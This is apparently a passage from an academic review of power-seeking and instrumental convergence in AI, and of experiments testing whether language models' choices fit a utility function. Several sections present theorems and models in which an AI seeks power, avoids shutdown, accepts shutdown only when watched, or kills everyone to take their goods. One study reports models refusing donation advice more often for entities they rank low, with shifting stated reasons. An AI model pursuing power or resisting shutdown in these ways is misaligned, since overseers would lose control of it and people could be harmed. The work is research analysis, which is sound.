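Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions and would like others to relax them. The most doubtful is that training picks at random among all the goals that fit, which would mean we couldn't infer what an agent wants in new states from its rewards in familiar ones. But the agent in CoinRun, which had learned the wrong goal, still applied it consistently to new levels. Similarly, an agent that accepted shutdown in a thousand training situations might go on accepting it everywhere, or it might have learned to accept it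 only when somebody was watching. We can't work out which is more likely by assuming that its goal was picked at random.

### Tarsney's theory of power

Tarsney thinks there is some truth in the claim that power is useful whatever an agent wants, and tries to state it without assuming that the agent collects rewards step by step. His agents choose between options that lead to further choices, to chance events and eventually to final outcomes. He assumes that they maximise expected utility, although he doubts the arguments that capable agents must do so. To represent our ignorance of an agent's goals, he draws its utility function from a probability distribution that meets three conditions:

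- Symmetry: swapping the utilities of two outcomes gives a utility function that is just as likely.
- Regularity: the distribution gives some probability to every region of possible utility functions, however small.
- Non-uniformity: the agent is almost certain to prefer some outcomes to others.

A goal is weakly convergent if an agent drawn in this way is at least as likely to choose the option that serves the goal as one that doesn't. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the option that serves the goal, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses that option with probability 1. In each case, the condition must hold for every distribution that meets the requirements.

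Tarsney defines power as the ability to bring about a wide range of probabilities over outcomes. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. In a weak position, the AI can aim at any one of them and has a 60 percent chance of getting it, with a 20 percent chance of each of the others. In a strong position, it has an 80 percent chance of getting the outcome it aims at and a 10 percent chance of each of the others. Whatever the AI prefers, it does better in the strong position unless it is indifferent between all three outcomes, so power in this sense is absolutely convergent.

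Suppose instead that the strong position improves only the AI's aim at A. An AI that cares only about B gains nothing, but no AI loses anything, since it can still do everything it could do before. Some AIs prefer the strong position and none prefer the weak one, so this kind of power is strictly convergent.

Tarsney replies to Gallow that these results are tautologies only in the sense that every mathematical truth might be one. They also have implications for how much an agent will risk to gain power. Suppose an AI gives A a utility of 1 and the other outcomes 0. Its expected utility is 0.6 in the weak position and 0.8 in the strong one. To move from the weak position to the strong one, it would accept up to a 25 percent risk of ending up with a utility of 0, because 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6.

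Tarsney applies the same reasoning to survival. An AI that survives can still do nothing, with roughly the same outcome as if it had been destroyed. Free information can't hurt an expected utility maximiser either, because the maximiser can ignore it. Neither argument uses the symmetry assumption, so we don't have to count the ways an AI can be off.

However, few real choices are so simple, because most actions, as Tarsney says, close off some possibilities that others leave open. An AI that gathers information uses up time, and a politician who wins an election gives up some privacy. Tarsney therefore tries a looser definition of power, which lets us swap the names of the outcomes before comparing two positions. An AI that can become a translator, a chess coach or a weather forecaster then has more power than one that can only be off, although neither can do what the other can. But this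 definition makes power only weakly convergent. To make it strictly convergent again, Tarsney has to require that, after the swap, the stronger position improves on the weaker one in every direction.

### When power does not rank the options

Tarsney also proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still be even weakly convergent. Suppose there are four outcomes. In one position, the AI can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three with 1/6 each.

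An AI that is easy to please gives one outcome a utility of 0 and the other three a utility of 1, so it prefers to rule out the bad outcome. An AI that is hard to please gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the other three a utility of 0, so it prefers to make the good outcome more likely. The table shows their expected utilities, and the last row adds a position in which the AI can pick an outcome.

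| What the AI can do | Easy to please | Hard to please |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out one outcome | 1 | 0.33 |
| Raise one outcome to 1/2 | 0.83 | 0.5 |
| Pick any outcome | 1 | 1 |

Tarsney's three conditions allow distributions in which almost every agent is easy to please and others in which almost every agent is hard to please. Whichever of the first two positions we call more powerful, most agents would choose the other under some allowed distribution. We could avoid this by defining the more powerful position as whichever one the AI prefers, but that is the definition Gallow called uninteresting, and we would have to know the AI's goals before we could say which position was more powerful.

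The last row of the table shows what Tarsney calls absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximiser can do better, whatever its goals are. Nobody is likely to have absolute power in practice, but being able to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty is almost as attractive. If an AI has a good chance of reaching such a position, we can predict more about its behaviour without knowing its goals.

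Even then, the prediction depends on how well the AI can do without seeking power. Suppose each AI in the table can only rule out one outcome. The hard-to-please AI would accept up to a two-thirds risk of ending up with nothing for a chance of absolute power. The easy-to-please AI already has an expected utility of 1, so it wouldn't accept any risk. Tarsney adds that if future AI systems live among many others, as people do now, they may have no realistic hope of anything like absolute power. Seeking power would then be risky and would often mean giving up other good things, so instrumental convergence might be of relatively little use in predicting what they will do.

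### Power over people

An agent can gain power in Tarsney's sense without taking it from anyone else. He imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that they would accept whatever toppings any one of them suggested. Each can get any pizza she wants, so each has absolute power. People start to lose power to each other when they want different things and won't give way.

Gallow's work also suggests that keeping options open and disempowering people may not go together. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), he found that agents with randomly selected desires are biased towards keeping those desires and towards "choices which afford more choices later on", though neither is guaranteed. But Thorstad reports Gallow's argument that disempowering people could close off options, for example by leaving the AI with fewer agents to interact with. Gallow distinguishes a bias towards keeping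 options open from a bias towards making it as likely as possible that they stay open. An agent could have the first without the second, just as someone might keep a spare key to her house without hiring a guard to make sure nobody changes the locks.

Turner and colleagues conjecture that the best policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but acknowledge that they don't yet understand formally when this happens. Thorstad complains that they only prove results about avoiding shutdown. These results mean that if an AI already has a plan that would disempower humanity, we may not be able to stop the plan by switching the AI off, but they don't show that the AI would have such a plan.

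Tarsney points out that even a 50 percent chance that a superintelligent AI would seek power is more than enough to worry about. But his theorems don't establish that probability for real AI systems, because they concern agents with randomly drawn goals, and he says he has given no argument that the goals of real systems will be anything like random.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, rejects instrumental convergence because of the same limits on computing that make perfect expected utility maximisation impractical. An AI that wanted to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider termites, rust, earthquakes, sunspots and every living person, and every way of dealing with each. But an AI could gather resources without doing this calculation. People save money partly because they can't list every emergency that might happen to them.

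### Two economic models with opposite conclusions

Economists who assume that an AI maximises expected utility can still reach very different conclusions about how dangerous it is. *A Basic Economics-Style Model of AI Existential Risk* is a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had complained that people worried about human extinction from AI had never produced a formal model of it. The paper starts from a standard model of exchange, in which everyone owns some goods, trades at market prices and always wants more of everything. One of the traders is a superintelligent AI, which can kill everyone else and take their goods before trading begins.

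Suppose the AI owns 10 of the 100 units of each good. If it trades, other people end up with some of the goods, whereas if it kills them, it gets all 100 units of each. The theorem is that there is always an equilibrium in which the AI kills everyone, and that no other equilibrium gives it a higher utility. The author admits that adding this option "feels almost like cheating", and doesn't claim to have found a subtle mechanism that sceptics had missed. The model is meant to make sceptics say which assumption they reject. They might doubt that an AI could kill everyone, that developers would give it such a utility function, or that it would maximise a utility function at all.

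Changing some of these assumptions shows how much they matter. Suppose there is only one good, and the AI owns 10 of the 100 units. If it attacks, it gets all 100 with probability q and otherwise ends up with nothing. If its utility is the number of units it owns, it attacks when q is above 10 percent. If its utility is the square root of that number, q has to be above about 32 percent. If it already owned 60 units, the two thresholds would be 60 and about 77 percent. It would never attack if it gave enough weight to people's lives.

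A reader of the model suggested adding production, because the AI might do better by trading with people who make things. Suppose people own 90 units and would sell the AI 10 more each year for services that cost it almost nothing. After nine years, the AI has gained as much from trade as it would have by killing them and taking their 90 units, and it can go on trading. But this protects people only as long as the AI can't make the goods more cheaply itself.

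In *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, a discussion paper from the IZA Institute of Labor Economics, Naudé (2022) argues that expected utility theory confines an AI to what the statistician Leonard Savage called a "small world", a decision problem narrow enough for the agent to list what might happen and how likely it is. He thinks AI systems that stay in such a world pose little risk of pursuing goals that conflict with ours, or of a sudden explosion in their intelligence.

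A chess program fits this description well. Its only actions are legal moves and its only outcomes are winning, drawing and losing, so it can't stop anyone from unplugging it, however well it plays. But this conclusion follows from the list of actions as directly as the killing does in the other model. If we added bribing the opponent to the list, a program whose only goal was winning might do it.

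Such a list is harder to write for newer systems like the "language agents" Tarsney describes. A user gives the agent a goal in ordinary words, a language model makes a plan, and other software carries it out and reports back. Nobody can say in advance everything such a system might try. Naudé doesn't claim that AI could never leave its small world. In 2022 he called the idea that AI would threaten humanity's existence "still science fiction", but much of his paper considers what would follow if AI became far more intelligent than people.

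Despite their opposite conclusions, the two models support similar precautions. If AI is safe because it can take only a few kinds of action, developers have a reason to limit the tools and accounts they give it and to check that it can't obtain others. The paper whose model has the AI kill everyone gives sceptics much the same advice. It says that anyone who thinks we are safe because AI lacks the means to kill us should want strong safeguards to keep it from ever acquiring them.

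## Do the choices of language models fit a utility function?

The theorems about power-seeking assume an agent with a utility function. Nobody writes one into a language model, so researchers have to test whether any utility function fits its choices. Most have adapted tests that economists and psychologists designed for people. Their results range from a very good fit to widespread inconsistency.

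### Budget tests

Researchers can give a language model the kind of budget test that more than a thousand Dutch adults took, and check its choices against GARP. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), by Yiting Chen and others, applied this method to GPT's choices about risky investments, payments at different dates, sharing money with someone else, and food. GPT's choices were more consistent than those of people in a parallel experiment. Its scores hardly changed when the prompt gave it a different age or gender, but they did change when the prompt framed the choice differently.

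That sensitivity to wording matters because a utility function over goods depends only on the quantities of those goods. "An apple costs £2" and "£1 buys half an apple" describe the same price, so the budget is the same under either wording. If the wording changes what the model buys, its purchases under the two wordings may violate GARP when combined, even if each set satisfies it alone.

A score also applies to only one version of a model. A new version is in effect a different decision-maker and needs its own test. As with people, we can infer little from a high score about how the model decides.

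### Fitting utilities to outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested a much wider range of choices in *Utility Engineering*. They used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10 percent fall in global poverty, and Japan granting citizenship to some AI systems. For each question, they showed the model two outcomes labelled A and B, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to reply with only the letter. They asked each question 20 times, with each outcome listed first in ten of them. If the model picked the kayak 17 times out of 20, they recorded an 85 percent probability of choosing it. "Prefers" here means only that the model picks one outcome more often than the other.

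They then fit a Thurstonian model, a standard tool for noisy choices. Each outcome has a mean utility μ and some random noise with variance σ², and on each occasion the chooser picks whichever outcome has the higher utility once the noise is added. The probability of picking x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below z.

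Suppose a car, a holiday and a kayak have mean utilities of 1, 0 and −1, and each has a variance of 0.5. The square root of the sum of any two variances is then 1. The language model picks the car over the holiday with probability Φ(1), or 84 percent, and the holiday over the kayak with the same probability. It should therefore pick the car over the kayak with probability Φ(2), or 98 percent, and we can predict this without asking about that pair. If it usually picked the kayak over the car instead, its choices would form a cycle, and no three means could fit them.

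The main test uses this kind of prediction. Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and Mazeika and colleagues used 8,965 of them to estimate 1,000 numbers, a mean and a variance for each outcome. They mostly chose pairs whose estimated means were close, since those answers are the most informative. They then checked how often the language model favoured the outcome with the higher mean in other, randomly chosen pairs. This held-out accuracy was 92.0 percent for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and 50.3 percent for a program that answered at random. So the procedure can fail, unlike the construction that gives utility 1 to whatever history actually happens.

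Asking in both orders matters because some models favour one letter. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered A whichever option was labelled A. It picked the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the sum was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o always answers A when it is indifferent. Averaging over the two orders then gives each option a probability of 50 percent. Averaging also made fitted utilities better at predicting held-out choices in a wide range of models, which supports this reading.

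The pattern could also be a preferential gap, like Anna's between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. If GPT-4o is indifferent between $3,000 and the car, an extra $100 should tip it at least slightly towards the money, whereas if it has a gap, it should keep answering A. The three sums are too far apart to distinguish indifference from a gap.

### Does coherence rise with scale?

Mazeika and colleagues ran these tests on 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models of very different sizes. They measured capability by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. A model's exam score correlated with its held-out accuracy at about 0.76. Larger models also gave more decisive answers.

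Circles also became rarer. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a circle, compared with the 25 percent expected from tossing a coin for each pair. But 500 outcomes form about 20.7 million triples, so even a rate of half a percent would mean about 100,000 circles. The claim that these models maximise a stable utility function is therefore literally false, as it was for most of the Dutch participants. The experiment does support the weaker claim that it is nearly true of the models' answers to these questions.

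The researchers added lotteries to the outcomes to test whether the answers fit expected utility theory as well as fitting a ranking. Suppose $100 has a fitted utility of 0.6 and getting nothing has −0.4. An even chance of each should then have a utility of 0.1. The average gap between a lottery's fitted utility and the expected utility of its prizes was smaller in more capable models, with a correlation of about −0.87. The gap was also smaller in these models for events with no stated probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election should be the average of the utilities of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by their chances.

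The researchers also checked that the result didn't depend on how they presented the questions. For GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, the fitted utilities stayed much the same when they translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options or put the questions after long passages of computer code. This is a useful kind of robustness analysis because it varies things that should make no difference. In the budget tests, by contrast, the framing did change the scores.

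Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense". Their data fit that claim, but they also fit a more modest one. The models' training texts contain a great deal of agreement about what is better than what, and a larger model may just reproduce that ranking more reliably. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training data explain another of their findings, that the utilities of different models become more alike as the models get larger. Choosing between the two claims depends partly on whether the utilities predict anything a model does outside the questionnaire.

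Comparing models is also a problem because the prompts don't describe the initial state of the world. Mazeika and colleagues give the example of a model that already believes cancer has been cured, which may assign a low utility to news of a cure because the news changes nothing for that model.

### Making a statement stronger

Each outcome appeared in about 36 of the pairs that Mazeika and colleagues used to estimate the utilities, so a held-out pair was a new combination of two outcomes already used in the estimation. The test shows that the utilities can predict missing comparisons between these outcomes, but not what happens if someone changes an outcome slightly.

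Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this. They took statements from the same collection, which they count as 510 outcomes, and kept those with a property that can vary in degree. Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each, forming a seven-level ladder with the original at level 4. People then revised 35 of the ladders. Finally, the OpenAI model GPT-5.5 checked them, for example by putting each ladder's seven versions in order without seeing their level numbers, which left 100 ladders.

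The researchers compared each level of each ladder with 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair with ten in each order, for a total of 420,000 questions per model. For each ladder and comparison statement, they drew a curve showing how often the model picked the ladder's statement at each of the seven levels. If the model's preferences are coherent, a better version should never do worse against the same alternative, so the curve should never fall.

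Suppose the ladder runs from a car that barely starts to a new one, and the alternative is a week's holiday. The table shows four possible curves, each giving the number of times out of 20 that the model picks the car.

| Curve | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 15 | 18 | Passes |
| One small dip | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 9 | 15 | 18 | Fails |
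| Sudden switch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | Passes |
| No change | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Passes |

The second curve fails because the model picks the car one fewer time at level 5 than at level 4. A large dip would be more serious because the model's preferences could then be circular. It could pick the level 5 car over the level 4 car, the level 4 car over the holiday, and the holiday over the level 5 car.

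Across 16 combinations of model and settings, an average of 59.5 percent of the curves passed. Yet when shown two levels of the same ladder side by side, the models picked the better one 97.3 percent of the time on average, so confusion about which level was better cannot explain most of the failures.

### How strict is this test?

Ajayi and colleagues tested three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, each with reasoning off and on. With reasoning on, a model writes out its thinking before it answers. The fourth column of the table is calculated from the third. Assuming dips are independent across the six steps between levels, it gives the chance of a dip at each step that would produce the observed share of passes.

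| Model | Reasoning | Curves with no dip | Implied chance of a dip per step | Curves with a significant trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | Off | 25.3% | 20% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | On | 58.2% | 9% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Off | 54.1% | 10% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | On | 74.3% | 5% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 standard | Off | 41.3% | 14% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 standard | On | 58.6% | 9% | 66.3% |

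A curve fails if it dips anywhere, so even a fairly low rate of dips makes many curves fail. With reasoning on, the standard model fails about four curves in ten, and a 9 percent chance of a dip at each step is enough to produce that result. The average pass rate of 59.5 percent corresponds to about an 8 percent chance of a dip per step. GPT-4o's utilities were also wrong on 8 percent of held-out pairs, although the two figures measure different things.

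Random variation alone could cause many dips. If a chooser's chance of picking the car rose by exactly 5 percentage points per level, from 35 to 65 percent, its preferences would be perfectly ordered. But with 20 trials at each level, it would have nearly a one in three chance at each step of picking the better car less often than the one before, and more than two thirds of its curves would fail. Ajayi and colleagues reduced this problem by setting the models' temperature to 0, which makes a model give its most probable answer and so usually repeat itself. The remaining variation is therefore probably smaller than in this example, but they don't report how many of the dips were as small as one answer.

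They also used measures that are less sensitive to small dips. One finds the closest curve that never falls and calculates how much of the variation it captures, on a scale up to 1. The second curve in the car example would score 0.997, and the models averaged 0.932. Another measure, a statistical test for a trend across the seven levels, found one in 77.2 percent of curves. The researchers also used a statement's level to predict choices in pairs they had set aside. Given one trial in which the model picked the ladder's statement and one in which it didn't, their formula gave the first a higher probability of that choice 91.8 percent of the time. This fell to about 66 percent when they shuffled the level numbers.

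The choices clearly respond to the strength of a statement, but how reliably they do so is disputed. For the standard model with reasoning off, 77.2 percent of curves have a significant trend but only 41.3 percent have no dip, so at least 35.9 percent have both a significant trend and a dip.

The strict test can also be too easy. A flat curve passes because it never dips, as in the last row of the car example, where the holiday beats every version of the car. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on had the best pass rate, 80.1 percent, but only 58.0 percent of its curves had a significant trend, so at least 22 percent passed without one. For all three sizes of GPT-5.4, turning reasoning on raised the pass rate but lowered the share of curves with a significant trend. Some of the improvement may come from curves becoming flat, and the rest from models ordering the levels more reliably.

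Reasoning didn't help every model. The pass rate of GLM-4.5-Hybrid, an open-weight model, fell from 79.5 to 70.7 percent with reasoning on. The pass rate also didn't rise steadily with model size. GPT-5.4 Mini beat the standard GPT-5.4 in both settings, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, did slightly better than the standard GPT-5.4 with reasoning on. Ajayi and colleagues suspect that distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, may make it more coherent. They haven't tested this, and 6 of their 16 configurations come from one family.

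Their results are closer to those of Mazeika and colleagues when the models choose between two levels of the same ladder. Scores then range from 90.8 percent for Ministral 3B, one of the smallest models, to 99.4 percent for the standard GPT-5.4 with reasoning on. Capability seems to help a model recognise which of two similar outcomes is better, but it doesn't reliably help when the same outcomes compete with something of a different kind.

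Pass rates also varied with the subject of the statement. With reasoning on, 89 percent of curves about life and species passed on average, compared with 43 percent for religion and 39 percent for personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training texts. This is plausible, but only one of the hundred ladders concerns religion and three concern personal freedom, so a few badly written statements could account for the low figures.

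### Judging what someone else wants

People increasingly use language models to make choices for them, and some software built for this asks the model how much a person would pay for something. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such answers fit a single utility function. The answers are judgements about a person, so the results are not direct evidence about any preferences the model itself may have.

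They asked for the most that the person would pay for an item, and for how much the price of one offer would have to change to make the person indifferent between it and another. Suppose a model reads a description of Anna's tastes and estimates that she would pay up to $400 for a morning flight and $300 for an evening one. The flights cost $250 and $200, so the morning flight is worth $150 more to her than it costs, and the evening flight $100 more. The evening flight would therefore have to be $50 cheaper to be as attractive. If the model answers $20 when asked for this price change directly, no single set of dollar values fits all its answers.

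A second check is whether price differences add up across a chain of offers. If a midday flight must be $10 cheaper to match the morning flight, and the evening flight must be $40 cheaper to match the midday one, then the evening flight should match the morning one when it is $50 cheaper.

Ford and colleagues applied both checks to six models' choices of flights, apartments and hotels, and found large inconsistencies, especially between the two kinds of question. They compared averages over repeated answers, so random variation is not a good explanation. The test concerns amounts of money as well as order, so a model could rank Anna's flights perfectly and still fail.

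It also assumes that an item's dollar value doesn't depend on how much money the person has left. That is reasonable for a hotel room but more doubtful for an apartment, since a high rent changes what else a tenant can afford. But a developer whose software adds and subtracts these dollar figures relies on the same assumption. If the figures vary with how the software prompts the model, the software may book a different flight depending on the prompt.

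### Choosing a task and then doing it

In the experiments on outcomes, models didn't receive what they chose. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) instead gave 20 models choices with a consequence. Each model chose between two tasks and then started work on the one it chose. The tasks included answering questions from Quora, work from 44 occupations, and shorter or longer versions of the same exercise.

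The models picked the shorter version of an exercise more often when it was tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. They tended to avoid questions if the person asking would dislike the honest answer. In the Quora experiment, the gap between the most and least popular types of question was usually large enough that the models would choose the most popular type over the least popular about 97 percent of the time.

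Wang and colleagues fitted a model closely related to the Thurstonian model and allowed for each language model's bias towards the first or second option. They found that more capable models had stronger preferences and fewer circular ones, which agrees with Mazeika and colleagues. This is useful support because the two studies used different tasks, models and measures of capability, and the choices in Wang and colleagues' study were about what to do next. But a study from the same year by Yamin and others, which Wang and colleagues cite, found only moderate coherence in language models' choices.

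Having to do the chosen task may not give a model a reason to choose carefully. A person who picks a dull job has to spend the afternoon on it, but nobody knows whether a tedious task is bad for a language model at all. The experiment is informative either way, because a user who offers an assistant two tasks can see which one it does and compare that with the fitted ranking.

### A fixed set and a new case

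These findings are compatible because a model can be consistent across the original statements without being consistent across every version of them. Mazeika and colleagues asked only about the originals, which are level 4 of each ladder, so they could not have seen a dip between levels 4 and 5.

Their fitted utility function is a list of 500 numbers, one for each outcome. It has no number for a slightly better car and doesn't imply that a better car has a higher utility. To predict anything about the better car, we have to add an assumption, such as that improving a good thing never lowers its utility. Economists make a similar assumption in consumer theory, that shoppers prefer more to less. Ajayi and colleagues tested the list and the assumption about improvements together.

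We can always fit a utility function to a set of pairwise choices if we can redescribe the outcomes whenever a choice doesn't fit, for example by treating "a car offered instead of a holiday" and "a car offered instead of a kayak" as different things. Ajayi and colleagues cite the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs for the view that a utility function can always be fitted, but this is too strong for a fixed list of outcomes. No utility function predicted the random program's choices, and nobody could have known beforehand that one would predict GPT-4o's.

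The two kinds of test also treat noise differently. The Thurstonian model assumes that the noise in one outcome's utility is independent of the noise in another's. Suppose a language model picks the level 5 car over the level 4 car 99 percent of the time, and picks the level 4 car over a holiday half the time. If every outcome's utility is equally noisy, it should also pick the level 5 car over the holiday 99 percent of the time.

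People often don't choose like this. Someone who would always take $101 over $100 might still be evenly split between either sum and a concert ticket, because the extra dollar settles the first choice but hardly affects the second. A language model that chose this way would have a stable ranking, but its curves would be nearly flat, and small accidental effects could easily produce dips. Some of the failures may therefore be evidence against the assumption of independent noise rather than against a stable ranking. Researchers could test this by checking whether dips are mostly small and occur where the two options are closely matched, or whether a model firmly prefers the better car in one comparison and firmly rejects it in the next. Ajayi and colleagues report that individual choices tend to be decisive, which is some evidence for the second possibility.

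Even their test with held-out pairs leaves part of the question open, because every level of every ladder also appears in the pairs they used to fit the formula. A harder test would be to leave out level 7 and use the other six to predict how often a model picks it. An even harder test would be to leave out whole ladders and predict a model's choices about cars from its choices about money and holidays.

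## How well do idealised agent models predict what trained AI does?

Even the hardest of these tests would only use a language model's answers to some questions to predict its answers to others. But economists who model AI workers and theorists who expect AI to seek power need to predict what a system does when given a task. Recent experiments suggest that the utilities fitted to a model's choices are little help in predicting how well it performs tasks, though they predict some of its advice.

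### Better work for a better cause

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models do better work when success would bring about an outcome they prefer. They first asked seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini, to choose between pairs of outcomes. Some outcomes were policies, and others were interventions to save people of a given religion or nationality, or animals of a given species. The researchers then fitted utilities to the choices, as Mazeika and colleagues had done, and these predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices on average.

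Each model then entered imaginary competitions to write an essay, a summary of a grant proposal, a report on a technical failure or a translation from Chinese. According to the prompt, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as conservation work to save 60 giant pandas, if the entry won. The model wrote one entry for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome in the bottom third. Three language-model judges compared the two entries without knowing which outcome each would fund.

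If the fitted utilities worked as incentives, the entry for the preferred outcome should usually have won. Across 8,400 pairs, it won an average of 51.2 percent of non-tied comparisons. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. The table compares this result with those of other changes to the prompt.

| First prompt | Second prompt | Wins for the first | 95% interval |
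|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Instruction to try hard | No such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" | "You are a skilled essayist" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The last three rows show that the models could write better or worse and that the judges could tell the difference. For example, when told to try hard, the models wrote failure reports that were about 66 words longer and used more rare words. Offering a preferred outcome did not reliably change any measured feature of the text after Zhou and Ackerman corrected for the number of features they had checked.

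A defender of the utility-maximiser model could object that it doesn't always predict a difference in care between the two prizes. Suppose extra care raises the chance of winning by 10 percentage points, and that the pandas have a utility of 10 and the less preferred outcome a utility of 1. Extra care then adds 1 to expected utility when the prize is the pandas and 0.1 when it is the other outcome. If the effort of extra care subtracts 0.5, the AI takes extra care only for the pandas. If the effort subtracts nothing, the AI takes extra care for both prizes, and if it subtracts 2, for neither.

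The other results make both of these explanations hard to defend. If care took no effort, the models would already have been writing as well as they could for any good cause, and telling them to try harder wouldn't have helped. It did help, even though the sponsor was funding a children's hospital in both versions of that prompt. If care took a lot of effort, the models should start to write better for the outcome they prefer once the stakes are high enough. Zhou and Ackerman found no such trend, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 people produced no better work than a competition with no stated prize. A defender could always assume that care takes even more effort, but would then have to explain why a short instruction is enough to get the models to make it.

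### What the null result leaves open

The interval rules out an effect close to the size of the instruction's, but a win rate of 52 or 53 percent remains possible. The utilities may also matter when they are far apart. Ackerman's post about the experiment, *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, reports one significant effect among the pairs with the largest gaps in utility. That effect came entirely from the policies, and Ackerman thinks the models wrote worse for policies they ranked low, rather than better for those they ranked high.

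An instruction to try hard is also not an incentive. Developers train language models to follow instructions, so the 76.8 percent shows that the judges can recognise better writing, but not how strong an incentive would have to be to produce it. The harmful outcomes are a fairer comparison because they appeared in the same part of the prompt as the preferred ones, but the researchers chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, such as bioweapons research.

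A reader of the post suggested that the models could probably tell the competition was fake. Ackerman replied that the harmful outcomes did change the writing, and that models rarely expressed suspicion when they wrote out their reasoning. His second point is stronger, because a model might react to the mention of bioweapons whether or not it expects a sponsor to pay for them.

Another reader asked how people would behave in the same experiment. Nobody has tested this, but a professional translator might translate no better when the work benefits pandas than when it benefits cockroaches. She might think every client is entitled to the same work whatever the cause, and training may have given language models a similar habit. In that case, the null result would reflect the habit and wouldn't show whether the models have preferences.

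The writing tasks were also chosen because models did better on them when told to do their best. Ackerman had first tried that instruction on standard tests of science, mathematics and coding, but scores didn't improve. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the most advanced models because of the cost. They conclude that apparently misaligned preferences are "not necessarily a safety concern". That is reasonable if the concern is that a model will secretly work harder for causes it prefers, but preferences can also affect what a model recommends.

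### Advice and refusals

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute studied five advanced models in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*. They asked each model which it preferred in every pair from a list of 72 potential donation recipients. In separate conversations, they asked which of the two a user should donate to. The rankings from the two questions were almost the same, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98, where 1 would mean an identical order. When a model had to divide $100,000 among 36 of the entities, it usually gave more to those it ranked higher.

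This test is much easier to pass than the writing competition. "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I give to?" are similar questions, and a model may answer both from the same general impression of which charity is better. The prompt also called the decision subjective, and Slama and colleagues admit that this may have given the models permission to use their own preferences.

The refusals are more surprising. Models often declined to say where a user should donate, and all five did so more often when the choice involved entities they ranked low. Three of the models also gave different reasons. They described the decision as personal in 96 to 99 percent of refusals involving the highest-ranked quarter of entities, compared with 51 to 61 percent for the lowest-ranked quarter. A user who saw only one of these replies could not notice the pattern.

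Slama and colleagues also tested whether models did better work for entities they ranked higher, by telling them that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a particular entity. Two models were slightly more accurate when they ranked the entity higher, one showed signs of the opposite, and two showed no clear relationship. The researchers found no effect on longer tasks in which models acted as agents. These results fit those of Zhou and Ackerman quite well, since a ranking can determine which name a model recommends without affecting how carefully it works.

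Models' preferences can also appear to differ between settings. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares choices in standard preference tests with choices in strategic games. In the tests, models appeared to put more weight on their partner's payoff and on the environment than they did in the games. An economist who used the tests to predict how a model would bargain might therefore overestimate its generosity.

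People's answers can also be poor guides to their actions. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* points out that broad personality traits only weakly predict particular behaviours in humans, and that asking people whether they intend to do a specific thing works much better. Language models may therefore have preferences even when their answers and actions differ, but the gap shows that a good fit to one kind of choice isn't enough to predict another.

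### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Another way to look for goals is to examine a system's errors. If an AI is pursuing the wrong goal, we might expect it to make the same mistake every time. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's errors into bias, which is how far its average answer is from the truth, and variance, which is how much its answers differ from each other.

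Suppose the right answer is 0 and a model answers the same question four times.

| Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Mean squared error | Share from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0% |
| 2, −2, 2, −2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 3, 1, 3, 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 20% |

The first two models are equally inaccurate, but only the first is wrong in a consistent way. Hägele and colleagues call the last column error-incoherence. They calculated it for several models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini, usually from at least 30 attempts at each question. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and multiple-choice questions about AI safety. They used similar formulas for errors that aren't numbers.

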